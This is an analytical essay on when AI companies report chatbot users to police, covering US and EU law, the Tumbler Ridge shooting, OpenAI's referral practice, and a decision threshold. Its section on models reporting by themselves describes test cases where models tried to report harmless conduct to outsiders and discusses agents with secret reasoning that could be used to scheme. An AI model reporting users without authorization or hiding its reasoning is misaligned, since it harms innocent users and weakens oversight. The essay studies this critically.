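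The Policing Project, a research group, counts at least 16 known wrongful arrests in which police relied on a false face match. The true number is probably higher. A lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union says some police deliberately avoid making notes about their use of AI, and a defendant who doesn't know about the match can't challenge it.

### Does the fear of a report keep people from asking?

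Reporting could also harm people the police never contact, by making them afraid to ask a chatbot for help. EFF argues that without privacy protections, users would be "chilled" from using AI to learn and to seek help. Al-Sibai quotes a public defender who worries about criminal defense lawyers, who often have to write about crimes. Both concerns are plausible, but neither comes with data, and there seems to be no published study of what chatbot users stopped asking after OpenAI disclosed its referrals.

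The closest studies come from other settings. Jonathon Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, examined traffic to 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism. Traffic fell abruptly after June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed the extent of US government surveillance. Reading an encyclopedia is legal, so the fall suggests surveillance can deter innocent people. But Penney studied secret monitoring by a government, and people may react differently to a company that reports only threats of violence.

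In *Doing Their Duty* (2014), Griffin Edwards compared US states over time and estimated that laws requiring therapists to warn a patient's potential victims raised homicides by about 5%. One explanation is that the laws lead some dangerous patients to avoid therapy or stop confiding in their therapists. The estimate seems high, since probably only a minority of killers were in therapy or considering it, and other differences between the states could account for part of it. Still, it gives some reason to doubt that more reporting always makes people safer.

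Even a weak deterrent would affect many people. *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* (Pfefferkorn, March 2026) put OpenAI's weekly users at more than a tenth of the world's population, or at least 800 million. If one in 10,000 of them hid a serious problem for fear of the police, that would be 80,000 people. This rate is hypothetical, but a company could estimate the real one by telling a random half of a group of volunteers about its reporting policy and comparing what the two halves were willing to ask.

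### What US law lets a company disclose

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally forbids online services from voluntarily disclosing the contents of their users' communications. But a company may give messages to a government body if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving "danger of death or serious physical injury" to someone requires disclosure without delay.

The exception permits a report but doesn't require one. It covers only communications relating to the emergency, so it would not justify sending the police a user's entire history. It also would not cover a suspected drug offense that put nobody in danger, although the wording of Anthropic's privacy policy could. A company might then argue that the user consented to the disclosure by accepting the policy. Another exception lets a company disclose communications to protect its own rights or property, which could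 apply to threats against its offices.

This assumes that the act covers chatbots. Pfefferkorn argues that it does, because courts have long treated what people type into websites as electronic communications. A federal agent's application for a warrant to OpenAI also cited the act, though Pfefferkorn concedes that the agent may simply have reused a template. If courts decided otherwise, users would be worse off, because the act would no longer restrict what a company could volunteer.

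Congress also set up a partial check on emergency disclosures. The Attorney General must report to the judiciary committees every year on how many accounts the Justice Department received message contents from through these disclosures, and summarize the grounds for disclosure in cases the department closed without charges. Reports to the FBI should fall under this rule, but reports that go only to local police do not. A closed case isn't necessarily a false positive, but these summaries would come closer to outcome data than anything the AI companies have published.

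### The duty to report child abuse material

Federal law imposes no general duty to report threats of violence in a chat, although some lawsuits and bills seek one. The U.S. Code's *Reporting requirements of providers* explicitly requires companies to report apparent child sexual abuse material to NCMEC once they actually know of it, but does not require them to search for it.

A company with at least 100 million monthly users faces a fine of up to $850,000 the first time it knowingly and willfully fails to report, and up to $1 million after that. The section that imposes these fines sets none for reporting an innocent person. The U.S. Code's *Limited liability for the reporting, storage, and handling of certain visual depictions* bars most lawsuits and criminal charges that arise from a company carrying out its duty to report. This protection doesn't apply if the company engaged in intentional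 misconduct or acted with actual malice, among other exceptions.

A company that is unsure about a picture therefore has a strong financial reason to report it. A later update to Pfefferkorn (2025), *Verizon and Its Cloud Vendor Must Face Lawsuit*, gives an extreme example. Amazon filed hundreds of thousands of reports in the first half of 2025 after scanning data for training AI models. It later said that it had over-reported to avoid missing anything, and that a high percentage of the reports were false positives.

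William Lawshe's lawsuit tested the limits of the immunity. He stored legal pornography of adults in Verizon's cloud, which was run by a contractor, Synchronoss. In January 2023 the system matched one picture to a file that NCMEC had tagged as "unconfirmed" abuse material. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida sets out his allegations in *Lawshe v. Verizon Communications Inc*. Synchronoss reported the match the same day, stating that it had viewed the whole image and that it showed a "pre-pubescent" minor. Lawshe said nobody had looked at the picture, and that anyone who did would have seen adults. Police searched nearly all his digital data and arrested him. He later got the charges dropped.

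In February 2025 the judge let Lawshe's defamation and privacy claims over that report go ahead. The judge reasoned that an "unconfirmed" tag did not trigger the duty to report, so the immunity did not apply. The false statement about viewing the image also made a claim of actual malice plausible. An earlier report about Lawshe kept its immunity because NCMEC had tagged the matching file as "apparent" abuse material, even though that picture too allegedly showed adults.

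The parties settled in January 2026, and the court then vacated its order, so it is no longer a precedent. Pfefferkorn welcomed this. She accepts that mistaken reports can ruin lives, but argues that courts can't examine tens of millions of reports one by one, and that companies might stop scanning if users could easily sue. Her argument is weaker for the few hundred police referrals that AI companies make about violence, since staff already review each one.

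The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, has made another case like Lawshe's harder to win. ZwillGen's *Fourth Circuit Clarifies Two Important Points for Providers* (2026) explains that the court interpreted the reporting duty broadly in a footnote to a March 2026 ruling. A broader duty means that the immunity covers more reports.

### Why the Fourth Amendment offers limited help

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution restricts searches by the government. It doesn't apply to a company that scans its own users' chats, unless the company acts as the government's agent. Under the *private-search doctrine*, police may also look at what a private party has already found, as long as they don't search beyond that.

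The leading case is *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), in which employees of a freight company opened a damaged package and found white powder. The Supreme Court held that a federal agent could then inspect the package without a warrant. In July 2026 the Eleventh Circuit extended this in *United States v. Brillhart* to a file that Google's software had identified by hash matching. An employee had earlier examined a file with the same hash, so the officer who opened the identified file learned nothing important that Google had not already found. Two other federal appeals courts agree and three disagree, according to a passage of the ruling quoted in *CA11*.

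If an employee reads a threatening conversation and sends it to the police, officers can probably read the same messages without a warrant. If the company also attaches months of chats that nobody has read, officers who open them may go beyond the private search. The argument for hash matching also applies poorly to a language model's judgment that a conversation is dangerous, because hash matching identifies identical files.

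The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) reported in May that no federal court had decided whether users can expect privacy in their chatbot histories. The Supreme Court has since ruled 6–3 that police conduct a search when they acquire phone location data from a company, according to Best Lawyers. The ruling may help chatbot users, but it concerned data that police had demanded, not data that a company had volunteered.

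Even winning this point outright would do little for an innocent person, because the usual remedy for an unlawful search is to exclude the evidence from a trial, and someone whom the police visit and clear is never tried.

### Suing over a mistaken report

Someone reported over a supposed threat can't use the child-abuse statute and would mostly have to rely on ordinary state law. A defamation claim requires a false statement of fact. If the company sent the police the user's exact words, it said nothing false about the user, and its view that the threat was credible may count as an opinion. So the user rarely has a good case if the model only misread the context. The case is better if the report contains facts the model invented. But most states protect people who report a crime to the police in good faith, even if they are wrong.

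To claim negligence, a user must show that the company owed them a duty to investigate carefully before reporting. Courts have generally been reluctant to impose that duty on people who contact the police, because they fear witnesses would stay silent. That reasoning is weaker for a company that has trained reviewers and the whole conversation than for a frightened neighbor. A user could instead sue under the Stored Communications Act, but the company has a complete defense if it relied in good faith on one of the Act's exceptions.

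It is less clear who would be liable when an agent reports someone on its own. The emergency exception depends on what the company believed, and possibly no one there had formed any belief about the supposed emergency before the agent emailed the police. The user or business that gave the agent its tools could also be sued. Defamation liability depends on what the speaker knew or should have known, and courts would have to adapt that test to a model that invents a witness.

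A person who sues police officers must overcome *qualified immunity*, which protects individual officers unless they violated a clearly established right. In September 2025, a federal judge denied it to deputies in Broward County, Florida, who had jailed the wrong woman for three days. The Institute for Justice's *Victory* (2025) says they overlooked obvious evidence of the mix-up. In *Jeter v. McKeithen*, by contrast, an officer arrested a high school student over two insulting Facebook posts. The state decided not to prosecute her, but the court granted the officer immunity.

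A wrongly reported chatbot user will often be in the student's position, because the officer can point to words the user wrote. A claim is more likely to succeed if police went to the wrong person altogether. A city has no qualified immunity, but it is liable only if its own policy, custom or failure to train caused the violation. That is why Fargo's lack of a written policy matters to Lipps.

### A broader duty and stronger rights in the European Union

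Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting services to inform the authorities promptly when they learn of information that raises a suspicion that a crime threatening someone's life or safety has happened, is happening or is likely to happen. A hosting service is one that stores information for its users, so a chatbot that saves conversations arguably qualifies, but this isn't settled.

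The European threshold is lower than the one in the US emergency exception because a suspicion is enough and the danger does not have to be imminent. A company that follows the article closely may therefore report more harmless users. The act does not require general monitoring and, according to its preamble, provides no legal basis for profiling users to look for crimes.

Europeans have more power to find out afterwards what happened. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a user can ask a company what data it holds about them and who received it, and have inaccurate data corrected. They can also claim compensation for financial or emotional harm from unlawful processing, if they can prove the harm. A report required by Article 18 of the Digital Services Act is unlikely to be unlawful merely because the suspicion was wrong.

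A separate directive lets people ask to see, correct or delete their data in police files. If the police refuse, people can have the national data-protection authority check for them. Governments may restrict access to protect an investigation. These rights also depend on enforcement, as the ICCL's complaint about the Irish police files on innocent people suggests.

### What a wrongly reported user can demand

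| Step | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Find out about the report | No general right to notice | Ask the company who received the data; the answer may be delayed during an investigation |
| Correct the company's file | Depends on state privacy law | Right to correct inaccurate data |
| Recover the account | The company's own appeal process | Right to a statement of reasons, if the chatbot is a hosting service |
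| Clear police records | Public-records request; expungement under state law | Request correction or deletion |
| Get compensation from the company | Defamation, negligence or privacy claim, with strong defenses | Claim for provable harm from unlawful processing |
| Get compensation from the police | Civil-rights lawsuit, subject to immunity | National law; also for unlawful processing of data |

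Before taking any of these steps, the user should save the conversation and ask the company in writing to preserve its copy, because the replies and earlier messages may be the best evidence of an innocent purpose. For CyberTipline reports, US companies must preserve what they submit for one year. Mark learned of his investigation after ten months, so even under today's rule he would have had only about two months to act.

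In the United States, the hardest step for a wrongly reported person is finding out about the report. Police who obtain a user's account records from a company don't have to tell the user, and the company may not either. The rules for CyberTipline reports are stricter. Police may show a defendant the parts of a report that relate to a pending charge, but a person who was never charged would need to show good cause and get a court order.

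A user whom the police question and quickly clear may have no remedy, because there is no arrest to expunge and no evidence to exclude. If the company sent only the user's real words, there may also be no false statement to sue over. The user can ask both the company and the police to add the outcome to their files, so that the next reviewer doesn't read the first report as a sign of danger, but no general rule in US law requires either to do so.

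## When an AI company or model should report

A company that never reported anyone would make no mistaken reports, but it would also fail to alert the authorities to users who go on to kill. The shooting in Tumbler Ridge, a town of 2,700 people in British Columbia, has become the main argument for reporting more. On February 10, 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and half-brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. The attack injured another 27 people, according to Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs secret*.

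### What OpenAI knew before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account after she had described gun violence over several days. Mint reports that employees who read the messages saw them as a sign of possible real-world violence and wanted to alert the police. OpenAI closed the account instead. She opened a second one, which the company says it discovered only after her name became public.

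OpenAI and the people suing it disagree about who overruled the employees. Lawsuits described in NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) allege that the investigations team recommended calling the Canadian police, and that the department responsible for public relations, led by Chris Lehane, rejected the advice. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, calls the claim that Lehane was involved "absolutely false" and says the investigators and the legal department report to Kwon himself. No court has ruled on this. If the allegation is true, it should also worry people who fear mistaken reports, because staff who base their decisions on likely publicity would have reason to report too many people after a scandal.

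OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologized to the town. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", according to Engadget's *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*.

OpenAI also loosened its referral criteria. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, its vice president of global policy promised a direct contact for Canadian police, regular reviews of the thresholds at which software flags violence, and better detection of banned users who open new accounts (O'Leary, 2026). Catching returning users could have exposed Van Rootselaar's second account without lowering the threshold for everyone else.

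### The lawsuits and Canada's demands

Victims' families, survivors, the local school district and the British Columbia government have filed 41 lawsuits against OpenAI in California. The province accuses the company of negligence and of designing an unsafe product, and wants it to pay for a new school. According to *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026), OpenAI asked the court on November 18 to dismiss all 41. The company argues that it had no duty to warn the police and that the First Amendment protects conversations with a chatbot.

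OpenAI has also asked to move the cases to British Columbia because the witnesses and records are there (Weichel, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, 2026). The families reply that nearly everyone who reviewed the account worked in California. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley will hear the motion on December 17, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026).

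On December 3 the judge ordered the release of Van Rootselaar's conversations with ChatGPT, with limited redactions. The court is due to unseal them on December 8, and outsiders may then be able to assess how strong the warning signs were. CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to show that the Stored Communications Act, which limits what online services may disclose, applies to ChatGPT. Whether the Act does apply remains open, because the judge was deciding only whether to seal records and OpenAI had the burden of proof.

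Florida's actions against OpenAI concern how ChatGPT treats its users more than whether OpenAI should report them. The state sued in June 2026, alleging that the company marketed ChatGPT as safe and failed to warn users of its dangers. Its attorney general is also conducting a criminal investigation over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, whose accused gunman allegedly asked ChatGPT for advice.

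Canadian ministers told OpenAI in February to change its practices or face legislation, The Logic reported. British Columbia had asked for a requirement to report violent content to police, but the federal government's digital safety bill, C-34, doesn't include one, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026). The province has since also asked for changes to the Criminal Code. The federal justice minister's office replied that existing criminal law applies equally to technology companies (CityNews' *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026)).

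The bill is not yet law. On December 1 the culture minister told reporters after a committee hearing that he was open to reasonable amendments, according to HeadTopics' *Miller Open to Amending Digital Safety Bill C-34 Amid Censorship Concerns* (2026). For now, OpenAI's looser criteria are a voluntary commitment.

### Does a chatbot company have a therapist's duty to warn?

In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a graduate student at the University of California, murdered Tatiana Tarasoff after telling his psychologist that he intended to kill her. The California Supreme Court ruled in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976) that therapists have a duty to protect people their patients threaten. Mark Stacey, whose wife died in the Tumbler Ridge attack, argued in an October filing that OpenAI had a similar duty because ChatGPT acted like a therapist for some users, including Van Rootselaar.

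Extending the duty to a chatbot company requires five premises:

1. The company knew, or should have known, that the user was dangerous.
2. Its relationship with the user was close enough to create a duty to protect other people.
3. The threat was specific enough to act on.
4. A report would have made the attack less likely.
5. A general duty to report would prevent more harm than it caused.

A company knows some things better than a therapist does, because it has an exact record of the conversations. In this case the record runs to more than 29,000 messages, according to the province and the school district. But a therapist knows who the patient is, can ask follow-up questions and can watch how the patient answers. In CityNews' *Expert warns of incorrect flagging amid OpenAI standard review* (2026), Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, says that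 a psychiatrist forms an opinion of the speaker during the conversation, whereas an AI system is just having the conversation.

People also role-play violence far more readily with chatbots than with therapists, so a threat typed to ChatGPT is weaker evidence of danger than the same threat made to a therapist. The difference is smaller once trained employees have read the messages. If the plaintiffs prove that OpenAI's reviewers found a credible threat and recommended calling the police, then the company, much like Poddar's psychologist, had a trained person's opinion that someone was dangerous.

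The relationship is harder to establish. OpenAI's lawyers say that neither the company nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist under California law. Even for someone who confided in ChatGPT every night, the difference from therapy is more than a technicality. The reviewers who judged Van Rootselaar dangerous had never spoken to her, and ChatGPT, which had, made no professional judgment. If a court accepted the comparison, users could also reasonably demand the confidentiality that therapists owe their patients.

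California has narrowed the therapist's duty since 1976. A later statute limited it, and courts require a specific threat, according to a case summary on the legal website Midpage. In August 2025, an appeals court held that the statute shielded a psychiatric hospital and a clinic from a suit that a woman brought after a patient fatally stabbed her husband (Kang, 2025, *Hospital, Clinic Exit Suit Over Man's Fatal Stabbing*).

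OpenAI says none of more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school. Mother Jones reported that the first account had discussed an attack on a famous shopping mall. If both are right, even a therapist who had heard the same things might not have owed a duty to the people at the school. A company can still have good moral reasons to report a threat when the law does not require it.

It is also uncertain whether a report would have helped. Poddar's psychologist alerted the campus police, who detained Poddar but released him because he seemed rational. Police already knew Van Rootselaar from earlier mental health contacts, according to The Independent's *OpenAI employees raised alarm about mass shooting suspect months ago*. Officers could have combined a report from OpenAI with what they knew, which makes it more valuable than a report about a stranger, but their earlier contacts had not prevented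 the attack.

The evidence on the last premise is thin and partly unfavorable. One study estimated that therapists' duty-to-warn laws raised homicides. A duty that applies only to what a company knows could also give the company a reason to know less, for example by reviewing fewer conversations or discouraging employees from writing down that a user seems dangerous.

The argument therefore makes a fairly convincing case for a duty to report threats that trained reviewers have judged credible, but a much weaker case for searching everyone's conversations for threats.

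### The case for restraint

OpenAI's staff had argued about this before the shooting. At a meeting in the summer of 2025, employees from several departments went through about ten cases, including that of the Texas teenager who had role-played a school shooting, to decide what the company should report. The investigations team wanted far more referrals than the 15 to 30 a year it was then making. The legal team, reportedly echoing Altman's views, wanted more privacy for users.

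After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, OpenAI explained why it had been cautious about reporting users to the police. It said that unannounced police visits can cause distress and that reporting too readily raises privacy concerns, according to CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026). The company also has a commercial interest in users feeling free to talk, but that doesn't make the distress less real.

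Leyton-Brown expects looser standards to produce more wrongful flags. His examples are parents who photographed a child in the bath and innocent people who struggled to get off no-fly lists. He doesn't oppose monitoring in principle, but thinks society rather than companies should decide how it works.

In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (2026), Michael Geist, a Canadian law professor, argues for disclosure instead of more reporting. He wants companies to publish their standards and the number of referrals they make each year. The government could step in if those standards proved too strict. He thinks a reporting duty for chatbots would logically extend to email, text messages and documents stored online, which covers almost everything people write.

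In BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*, Sharon Polsky of the Privacy and Access Council of Canada asks how far private companies should have to work for the state.

Bill C-34 allows fines of up to 3% of a company's global revenue. In Epoch Times' *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, Luke Neilson of the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, a Canadian civil-liberties group, predicts that these penalties will lead companies to send police doubtful cases to be on the safe side. His reading of the bill is somewhat alarmist, because it would require a company to describe its criteria for telling the police "if any exist", which is not an order to report anyone. But he is right about the incentives, because a company could face large damages for an attack it failed to report, while existing immunities and defenses often protect it when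 it reports an innocent person.

Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, instead sees the company's incentives as a reason to require companies to report violent threats. He told NPR that the only people checking the safety systems are those who profit from them. Geist's proposal would partly address this concern by letting outsiders see the standards. It would not help if a company applied a reasonable standard badly.

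### A rule for deciding when to report

The two sides disagree partly about facts and partly about how to weigh one kind of harm against another. The threshold used earlier to compare refusals with reports can separate these, once its benefit term is split in two. Let

- *p* be the probability that the threat is real;
- *F* be the harm of a wrongful report;
- *L* be the harm that the user threatens to cause;
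- *r* be the chance that a report prevents that harm.

The benefit of a correct report is then *rL* on average, so reporting does more good than harm when

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *rL*)

If *rL* is 99 times *F*, the company should report at any probability above 1%. If *rL* is 9 times *F*, the threshold rises to 10%.

In cases right at the threshold, the ratio of *rL* to *F* is also the number of innocent people the rule would accept reporting for each real threat. A threshold of 1% means accepting 99 wrongful reports for each correct one in those cases. Stating the ratio this way makes it easier to see whether one believes the numbers.

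Here are some hypothetical values, with the harm of a wrongful report set at 1:

| Suspected conduct | *L* | *r* | *rL* | Report when *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Killing, police well placed to stop it | 1,000 | 50% | 500 | 0.2% |
| Killing, report has a modest effect | 1,000 | 10% | 100 | 1% |
| Killing, report rarely helps | 1,000 | 1% | 10 | 9% |
| Possession of a small amount of a drug | 2 | 25% | 0.5 | 67% |

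Reporting a suspected drug offense requires a much higher probability that the suspicion is correct, because there is far less harm to prevent, while a wrongful police visit or arrest can be just as bad for the innocent person. The actual probability is also likely to be lower, since a model may misidentify the substance, overlook an exemption or not know about a prescription.

A correct report can also do harm, which the rule leaves out. If that harm is *C*, the threshold becomes *F* / (*F* + *rL* − *C*), as long as *rL* is larger than *C*. If it isn't, no probability is high enough to justify a report. That may well be true for a person who has a few pills for their own use, because an arrest could damage their life more than the pills would. For a planned killing, *C* hardly affects the threshold. A suspected sale of fentanyl falls between these cases, since other people could die.

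The threshold for reporting also depends on how the police respond. Suppose *rL* is 99 and a quiet check of records does 1 unit of harm to an innocent person, while an armed search does 10. The threshold is then 1% for the check and about 9% for the search. A company can't choose how officers respond, but it can tell them how urgent the danger seems and what nobody has verified.

OpenAI's requirement that a risk be "imminent" seems odd, because a distant danger can be as serious as an immediate one and police have more time to look into it without sending armed officers. Eight months before the Tumbler Ridge attack, they would have had time for a careful inquiry. The requirement makes more sense as a limit on how much private information about users a company passes on, since many people have violent thoughts that fade within weeks without being acted on.

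The rule has other gaps that push in both directions:

- **It compares reporting with doing nothing.** A company can usually do something milder, or gather more information and decide again the next day.
- **It treats cases as separate.** If companies report ten times as many people, police have less time for each, so *r* falls. Other users may also stop confiding in a chatbot.
- **It assumes that someone knows the numbers.** In the earlier worked example, only about 7% of the cases that survived one review were real. A reviewer who was alarmed by each of them might have guessed 50%.
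- **It adds up harms to different people.** Some readers will think it unfair to send police to 99 innocent people to stop one attack, even if the total harm is smaller.

The third gap is the most serious in practice. No company has published the data needed to estimate *p* for its referrals, and *r* may be even harder to measure. The rule can still show which assumptions a policy depends on. For example, a company that reports people with a 1% chance of being dangerous must believe that the threatened harm is enormous and that police can often prevent it.

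### Should a model report by itself?

Someone can want companies to report more and still oppose reports that a model sends on its own. A model usually sees fewer facts than a company's reviewers, and nobody checks its conclusion before the report is sent. In Anthropic's Petri tests, some models even tried to report harmless conduct.

The essay *AIs as Whistleblowers* argues for limited reporting by AI models, inside AI companies. As agents take over more of these companies' research, employees may no longer know the work well enough to notice theft or a broken safety rule. The essay proposes that companies give their internal agents reporting channels and train the agents to use them. In its example, an agent improving a training program finds that an outside account can open unreleased models. The agent's user has switched off the security alerts, and the agent reports this without telling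 the user.

Under the essay's draft instructions, an agent should weigh how likely and how serious the misconduct is, and whether a human employee might know something that explains it. For instance, if an agent notices that someone has removed three cases from a safety test, calling them unreliable, it should check the records first. If two senior engineers approved the change and better tests replaced the removed cases, the agent should report nothing.

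The essay also raises concerns about false positives. AI systems may have less context than employees and be worse at judging probabilities, and the resulting flood of mistaken reports could "drown out legitimate reports". The essay recommends aiming for agents that are no worse than human whistleblowers, and having companies act on the agents' reports as little as possible until tests show how reliable they are.

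Secrecy is another weakness. The draft tells the agent not to alert a user who may be responsible, which is sensible if the user is stealing but denies an innocent user, the person best able to explain, the chance to do so. The agent may also need a private workspace and reasoning that the user can't read. The author concedes that a misaligned agent could use these to scheme, and wants company monitors to keep access to both.

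An internal report at least goes to a colleague who can check it before anyone calls the police. The essay does not settle whether an agent should report to outsiders, including law enforcement, when no approved channel exists. The evidence on hallucinated suspicion is a strong reason for agents not to do so for now.

OpenAI and Anthropic take much the same view in their published rules for their models. OpenAI's Model Spec tells its models not to enforce law or morality. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude says that reporting severe misconduct to outsiders could be right in principle once other options have failed. But it asks Claude to rule out unauthorized whistleblowing for now, because the model's judgment isn't good enough and mistakes could be serious.

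Models don't always follow the rules their developers write. *AIs as Whistleblowers* quotes Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7, which describes whistleblowing in tests as still "unintended behavior". Anthropic advises against giving the model powerful tools in settings where it may see what looks like evidence of serious wrongdoing by an institution. A business that lets an agent handle both its accounts and its email is close to that description.

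Permission to report could also turn into an obligation. The O'Reilly essay predicts that once lawmakers know a model can notify the police about crime, they will require it to. Its author recalls working at Bell Labs in 1977, when a colleague found a way to count the coins people lost in pay phones on failed calls. The manager told everyone never to mention the method, because regulators might then require the phone companies to count the money and hand it over.

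The essay predicts that the victims of such a requirement would include safety researchers testing the models and people who are just curious about how nuclear weapons work. So far, the demands in Canada have targeted companies and their staff. The prediction has not come true for autonomous reports, but British Columbia's request shows how quickly a voluntary practice can lead to calls for a legal duty.

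### Milder responses

Most suspicions don't require a choice between silence and the police.

| Response | Cost to an innocent user | Limit if the danger is real |
|---|---|---|
| Ask what the request is for | A short explanation | The user may lie |
| Refuse to help | A lost answer | The user may find the information elsewhere |
| Direct the user to a crisis service | An interruption | The user may ignore it |
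| Escalate inside the company | A stranger reads private messages | Nothing changes until someone acts |
| Restrict or close the account | Lost access and possibly lost work | The user may open another account |
| Alert a trusted contact | Embarrassment and lost privacy | The contact may be unable to help, or may be the target |

Each response is justified at a different probability of danger, and the least disruptive ones make sense even when that probability is low. Asking questions and escalating can also provide new evidence, which refusing mostly does not.

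Bill C-34 would make one of the milder steps compulsory. According to the text published by the Parliament of Canada, when a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, a chatbot would have to interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a suitable crisis service where a person is available at that moment. Neilson worries that the service could be the police. But the user would decide whether to make contact, and this part of the bill does not require the company to send the conversation to anyone.

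A misreading would annoy a novelist for a few seconds. The message might lead someone in a crisis to get help, although a person who has decided to carry out an attack would probably close it.

Closing an account did not stop Van Rootselaar. A ban can even leave a company with less information about a user, who may return under another name without reviewers connecting the new messages with the old ones. Restricting the account while continuing to review it would preserve that connection, but it would also mean closer surveillance of someone who may be harmless.

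OpenAI lets parents link their accounts to a teenager's, and may notify them if its software and reviewers detect signs of acute distress. Parents get only the information they need to support the teenager and cannot read the conversations. In April 2026 the company announced a similar feature for adults, who would choose a trusted contact in advance. This feature is meant for users who need support, so it may not suit someone who is threatening others.

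A relative can judge far better than a reviewer whether a message was a joke, and can ask the user about it without involving armed police. But Van Rootselaar's first victims were her mother and half-brother. An alert might have helped her mother to act, or it might have provoked a confrontation. Before contacting a relative, a company should check whether the user has expressed anger at that person.

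### Auditing reports and letting people appeal

In March 2026 Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, asked OpenAI to review every message it had flagged in the previous year and reconsider whether the police should see it. Altman told him the review was already under way, according to *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026). OpenAI has not published any results.

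Such a review can find people the company should have reported, but not people it reported wrongly. It will most likely lead to new referrals, some of them about users who had a bad week many months earlier and have done nothing since.

A fuller audit would follow up the referrals the company had already made. OpenAI made about 200 in a quarter, few enough to check every one. After perhaps six months, the company would ask each police force whether officers had found evidence of a real threat, evidence of an innocent explanation, or too little to say. Unresolved cases would be counted separately, because treating them as correct would hide errors and treating them as wrong would exaggerate the number of errors.

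The audit should also include a random sample of cases that staff dismissed, judged again by different reviewers who don't know the first decision. This would show how consistently people apply the criteria, but not what every dismissed user went on to do. Sending all the names to the police to find out would defeat the purpose, because it would mean reporting everyone in the sample.

Bill C-34 would provide some of the raw figures for social media. A platform would have to tell the new regulator how many times it notified the police about a risk of death or serious injury, which forces it notified, and in what circumstances. The public version of its plan would leave out the circumstances. According to Neilson, chatbot companies would have to describe any criteria and processes they have for notifying police. These disclosures would not show how many reports were right, so a regulator would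 have to ask for outcomes separately.

Notifying the person reported is harder, because a real attacker who learns of the report could destroy evidence or act sooner. Under the bill, for example, a social media company that removes a post may not mention a related police report when it tells the user about the removal. As drafted, that ban has no end date. A better rule would delay notice until police have finished investigating, or for a fixed period that a judge could extend. US wiretap law works similarly, generally requiring notice within 90 days after the surveillance ends unless a judge postpones it.

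The notice should include the messages the company sent the police and the reasons it gave, with any information about other people removed. An appeal should go to someone who took no part in the original decision. A successful appeal can't undo a police visit, but it could restore the account and oblige the company to send the police a correction. Companies should count those corrections in their published figures. They should also count mistakes that police report back, because many wrongly reported people will be too frightened or embarrassed to appeal.
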